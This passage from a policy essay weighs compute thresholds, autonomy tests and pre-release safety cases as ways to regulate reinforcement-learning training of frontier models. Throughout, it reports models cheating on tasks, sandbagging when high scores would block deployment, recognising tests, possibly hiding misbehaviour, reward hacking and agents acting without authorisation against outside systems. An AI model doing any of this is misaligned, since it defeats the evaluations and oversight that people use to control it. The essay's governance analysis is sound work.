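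The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, suits METR's purpose of measuring what a model can do within the rules, but a law that used it could impose fewer duties on a model because it cheats. Suppose a model can honestly complete 70% of eight-hour tasks but cheats on 40% of its attempts at random. Its recorded success rate is 42%, so its horizon falls below eight hours. Counting cheating as success avoids this problem, but it may credit the model with abilities it doesn't have, since copying an answer can be much easier than working it out. A regulator concerned with loss of control should want both figures, because a large gap between them is a warning that the model often reaches its goals by forbidden means.

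Harder tasks would help with only part of the problem. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged collection of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already complete almost all of it. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to do them first. Twenty tasks of 200 hours each, with three people attempting each one, would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Each new collection can also shift the scores. When METR (2026) introduced the present one in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. They changed somewhat, though mostly within the earlier margins of error. A legal threshold in hours would therefore have to specify the collection of tasks.

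Results also depend on how much compute the evaluator lets the model use during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models benefit more from additional compute, so a fixed compute limit increasingly understates their ability. A developer who wanted a low score could run the test with little compute.

The model being tested may also affect the result. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI's tests of o3 had already shown that a model may underperform on purpose when a high score would stop its deployment. Under a legal trigger, high scores would have real consequences of this kind.

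Measures of a model's propensity to misbehave are even harder to use as a trigger. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and shared the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A low score could therefore mean either a safer model or a more dangerous one. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

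Even under METR's present access, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A law that relied on such tests would have to give evaluators a right to publish, or at least to report to the regulator.

### A rule that combines compute and autonomy

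A single rule could use compute to determine which developers must test their models, and measured autonomy to determine what those developers must then do. The thresholds in the following example are invented.

Any developer whose model has used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including training by earlier developers, must have it tested. The developer must repeat the test whenever the model's reinforcement-learning compute has grown fourfold. Evaluators choose the harness and allow generous inference compute. They report the upper end of the 95% range with cheating counted as failure, and the central estimate with cheating counted as success. The higher figure determines the duties:

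- Under 2 hours: report the result to the regulator.
- From 2 to 16 hours: also isolate the model during training and testing, monitor its actions and report incidents.
- Over 16 hours: also give outside evaluators access to training records, and make a detailed case that the model is safe before using it widely inside the company.

The top level starts where METR's measurements become unreliable, so the strictest duties apply by default to any model too capable for the tests to measure. This gives the model's developer a reason to pay for better tests.

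| Model | Training compute | Horizon used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small agent | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | None | No test required |
| Invented chat model with little reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30 minutes | Report only |
| Distilled agent the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 hours (invented) | Isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Undisclosed, presumably above 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.8 hours | Isolation and monitoring |
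| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed, presumably above 10²⁴ FLOP | Over 270 hours | Strictest duties |

The EU's compute threshold would reverse the result for two of these models, presuming systemic risk for the chat model but not for the distilled agent, although the agent can work alone for much longer. The combined rule also handles a small but effective reinforcement-learning stage. R1-Zero's training added less than half a percent to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, but it took about 20 times as many GPU-hours as V3's whole post-training. The fourfold rule would therefore very probably have required a new test, and any gain in autonomy would have counted in full.

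The lower compute threshold would cover many more models. Testing each of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted above 10²⁴ FLOP twice would take 100 to 200 evaluations, which METR couldn't do at its present size. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements past a model's release or lead it to skip a model. Regulators could start at 10²⁵ FLOP and lower the threshold as more evaluators become available, but the distilled agent would not be covered in the meantime.

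Cohen's objection also applies, because a sufficiently capable model might fail the test on purpose. Regulators could reduce this danger by imposing the strictest duties above a much higher compute level, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, whatever the model's score, so that a very large model with a surprisingly short horizon would get more scrutiny.

A horizon test would still miss training that changes what a model tends to do without making it more capable. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, 24 steps of training on faulty tests made a chat model broadly misaligned, but wouldn't necessarily have lengthened its horizon. A horizon test also can't be run until a model is already able to act, and the Hugging Face attack showed that running the test can be dangerous.

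## Placing duties on the training run before release

Most legal duties on AI developers take effect around a model's release, but a model can act and do harm months earlier, during reinforcement learning or internal testing. EU and Californian law cover part of this period but provide no procedure for stopping a run. In autumn 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to justify a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it, and Dario Amodei proposed that the US government should have the power to block one. Such duties could directly address tasks, graders and access, which a FLOP count leaves out. Their main weakness is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

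### Harm before release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at release would not have applied to it. NDTV reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Pistillo and colleagues trace this year's first real losses of control, which involved all the leading companies, to models that those companies were using internally. They cite Anthropic's figure that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August.

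A release check can still protect customers. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it more deceptive than its predecessor and too willing to act without permission. But by then the model had been through training and internal testing. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement-learning runs on the same base model, which suggests it thinks the faults can be fixed at that stage. A check during the original run might have found them sooner.

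### What present law requires during training

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run, so a provider of a model with systemic risk should assess and reduce risk throughout later training, including reinforcement learning. The provider may also have to notify the Commission before training starts, but it doesn't have to wait for approval, and a notice about compute gives the Commission little information about the tasks the model will be trained on.

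It is much less clear whether the AI Act's duties apply to a model that never goes on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can plausibly connect a commercial model's early training to the provider's later duties, but that is harder with a research model that no customer will use.

California's Senate Bill 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. A reinforcement-learning run could start and finish between two summaries, and the law doesn't require an official to approve it.

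OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's law and the EU rules, shows how one developer interprets these duties. It applies its risk process to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight.

### A safety case for a reinforcement-learning run

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a model is safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

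OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The word "continuing" matters because the model changes as it trains, so evidence from the start of a run may no longer describe the model a month later.

Suppose a developer wants to continue a run for another 500 steps. Its main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company during those steps. To support this, it could argue that the model can't reach outside systems, that training isn't rewarding attempts to do so, and that staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it. Each argument needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can reject one without judging the whole model. In the run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, agents earned rewards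 by exploiting holes in their environments. A reviewer who saw those rollouts would have had good reason to reject the second argument.

Testing alone can't support a claim this strong. At Xiaomi's rate of about 25,000 rollouts per step, 500 steps produce 12.5 million rollouts. To keep the chance of any serious escape below 1%, the chance per rollout must be below about one in 1.25 billion. Even a million test rollouts without an escape would be consistent with about 37 escapes in the 500 steps. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on limiting the model's access, and to explain why its safeguards wouldn't all fail together.

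OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's more modest initial guidelines call for developers to check training data, partly by hand, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. If an agent appears to misbehave, the developer should alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

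OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and again when it moves from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Everyone in this process belongs to OpenAI or its foundation, so it depends on their willingness to stop a run the company wants to finish.

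### Outside evaluators and the power to block

Amodei's proposals of 30 November would give outsiders that power. He writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. He now wants developers to assess the risks of training and internal use too. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that lists the proposals in detail, says developers would have to do this before training a new frontier model or using it internally.

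Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would then test the model for dangers including loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block further training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. Evaluators would also work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, an arrangement Amodei models on bank supervision.

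A separate power would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Amodei suggests giving this role to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body. The agency could block a model that passed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no immediate danger. According to HotAir, Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. Like an autonomy trigger, this rule would not require regulators to decide how much weight to give reinforcement-learning compute. But there is no model to test before training starts, so the agency would have to rely on forecasts at first, then test versions of the model during the run. Reinforcement learning would be a natural time for those tests, since the model can already act by then.

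A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in September was weaker. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. A court process suits a release better than a training run, because a developer can postpone a release while the judge decides, but a model in training keeps changing unless the court orders a halt in the meantime.

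OpenAI's leaders published a related proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and would base the first limit on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. Some lawmakers consider such conditions inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

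### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help improve later frontier models. According to WSOC-TV, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

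Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, which according to Lotz begins after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier". In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would remove about 12% of the time each model could help build the next, and a 90-day wait would remove 75%. Research would slow by less than these percentages because staff could keep using the previous model.

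Reinforcement learning makes the rule harder to write because a developer can keep training a finished model for months. If every update restarted a 60-day wait, a company that updated its model monthly could never use it for this research. If none did, the model could become much more capable without another wait. The law would need a test for when an updated model counts as new, perhaps based on a measured gain in capability. Amodei's likely exception for safety work raises a similar difficulty, because repairing a faulty grader can make the next model both safer and more capable.

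The wait does nothing about harm during the training that precedes it. It is useful for reinforcement learning because the new model might otherwise write tasks or grade rollouts for the next model's run before anyone had studied its faults.

### Reporting how much agents decide

Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research to agents "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents already do most of the work, including supplying rewards in post-training. They also do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million.

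People still decide whether to start expensive runs and release models, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating these decisions too. They propose that CAISSI set up a task force to write a minimum reporting standard, focused on how far agents have taken over reviewing and decision-making. Companies would report to the government directly or through the safety reports required by existing and proposed laws.

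A reporting standard would help a regulator judge how much to trust a safety case, though it wouldn't stop a run. If one agent designed the tasks, another graded the rollouts and a third summarised the results, the person who approved the run might have seen almost none of the evidence. An error shared by all three agents could go undetected at every stage.

### What a filing on a reinforcement-learning run could contain

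The experiments and incidents suggest that a regulator would need the following information about a run, which a developer could file beforehand and update when the run changed substantially.

| Subject | What the developer reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Types of task and each type's share of compute | A run on Go carries different risks from a run on computer break-ins |
| Length | Typical and longest rollouts, in tokens and actions | Long tasks offer more shortcuts and fewer honest successes |
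| Access | Tools, outside systems and contact with other agents | Access limits the harm a model can do during training |
| Rewards | What graders check, and how often independent checks disagree with them | Training reinforces whatever the graders miss |
| Solvability | Share of tasks that someone has solved in the intended way | Impossible tasks reward only cheating |
| Reward hacking | Number and seriousness of cases, how many earned a reward, and how many rollouts the developer checked | A rising rate can show that training is spreading a bad habit |

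The last entry needs careful treatment, because a developer that looks harder will find more hacks. Blocking runs simply for having many reported hacks would penalise the most thorough developers. The regulator would do better to require developers to do a minimum amount of searching, and to intervene when a developer keeps rewarding a hack it knows about.

An outside evaluator could check a reported hack rate by sampling. If 300 randomly chosen rewarded rollouts contain no hacks, the true rate among rewarded rollouts is below 1% with about 95% confidence, assuming the evaluator recognises every hack. Checking a claim of 0.1% takes 3,000 rollouts. A rollout on one of Xiaomi's long tasks is about as long as a novel. At six hours each, reading 300 would take one person about a year, so evaluators would need AI to do much of the reading. This raises the same problem Pistillo and colleagues describe,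 although an evaluator could at least use a different developer's model.

A compute threshold for filing would miss very small runs like Jose and Stastny's, but requiring a full filing for every small experiment would overwhelm developers and regulators. One compromise is to require a short form for small runs on models that are already highly capable, and a full filing only if the developer wants to keep the resulting model for further training or wider use.

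### Cost and trade secrets

OpenAI's experience after July gives some idea of the cost of stricter training. Meeting its new security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and its wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered, according to Help Net Security. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning stage. If monitoring added 20% to that part alone, the whole stage would cost about 9% more. A developer could absorb that more easily than a long delay. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This supports setting the same rules for all developers, since a company that delays alone loses ground.

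A detailed filing would also show competitors how to train a similar model. Under Amodei's plan, developers would publicly disclose serious incidents but could share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators. The same division would work for reinforcement learning. The public could see broad task types and rates of reward hacking, while evaluators saw the tasks and graders themselves. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators inside the companies are not getting everything that "employee-like access" promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A law would have to specify which records companies must show evaluators.

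### Who checks the developer

Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law alongside its own scaling policy. The scaling policy also leaves the company considerable freedom. In it, Anthropic says that Risk Reports will address whether the risks of training or deploying its models are justified, but describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

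A filing about a particular run is somewhat harder to game than a general report, because an evaluator can compare it with stored rollouts and grader code. This comparison works only if the developer has kept complete records and can't choose which ones the evaluator sees.

Outside evaluators may also lack independence. HotAir argues that the organisations able to do the work share funders and personal ties with Anthropic, so Amodei's plan would put his associates in charge of his competitors. Its claim that Anthropic built or funded all the relevant expertise is an exaggeration, since the UK government has its own institute that tests models. But the conflict of interest is a fair concern in such a small field. Governments would reduce it by employing evaluators directly, as they do for bank supervision, or by barring evaluators with financial ties to any developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic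 plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could write useful technical standards but would be a poor judge of whether its founders had met them.

### Smaller and foreign developers

Filing costs burden a small company more than they burden Anthropic. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. An objection in HotAir is that Anthropic's draft bill defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of California's threshold and, according to the objection, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. A threshold that low would bring in more companies, but it would also cover Cursor's Composer 2.5, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of it after the original pretraining. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss that model, one of the clearest cases of very heavy post-training.

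HotAir argues that Chinese developers would remain outside an American law and would never admit Western auditors, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is already close to GPT-6 Astra on one index. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending remote access to data centres from there. He says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day wait could take up a good part of that, although it would restrict only one use of each new model.

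An American law could still cover American companies that download a Chinese model and train it further, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, if the duty applied to each training run rather than only to the original developer. Cursor could then report on its own tasks and graders, but not on Moonshot's earlier reinforcement learning unless Moonshot chose to share the records.
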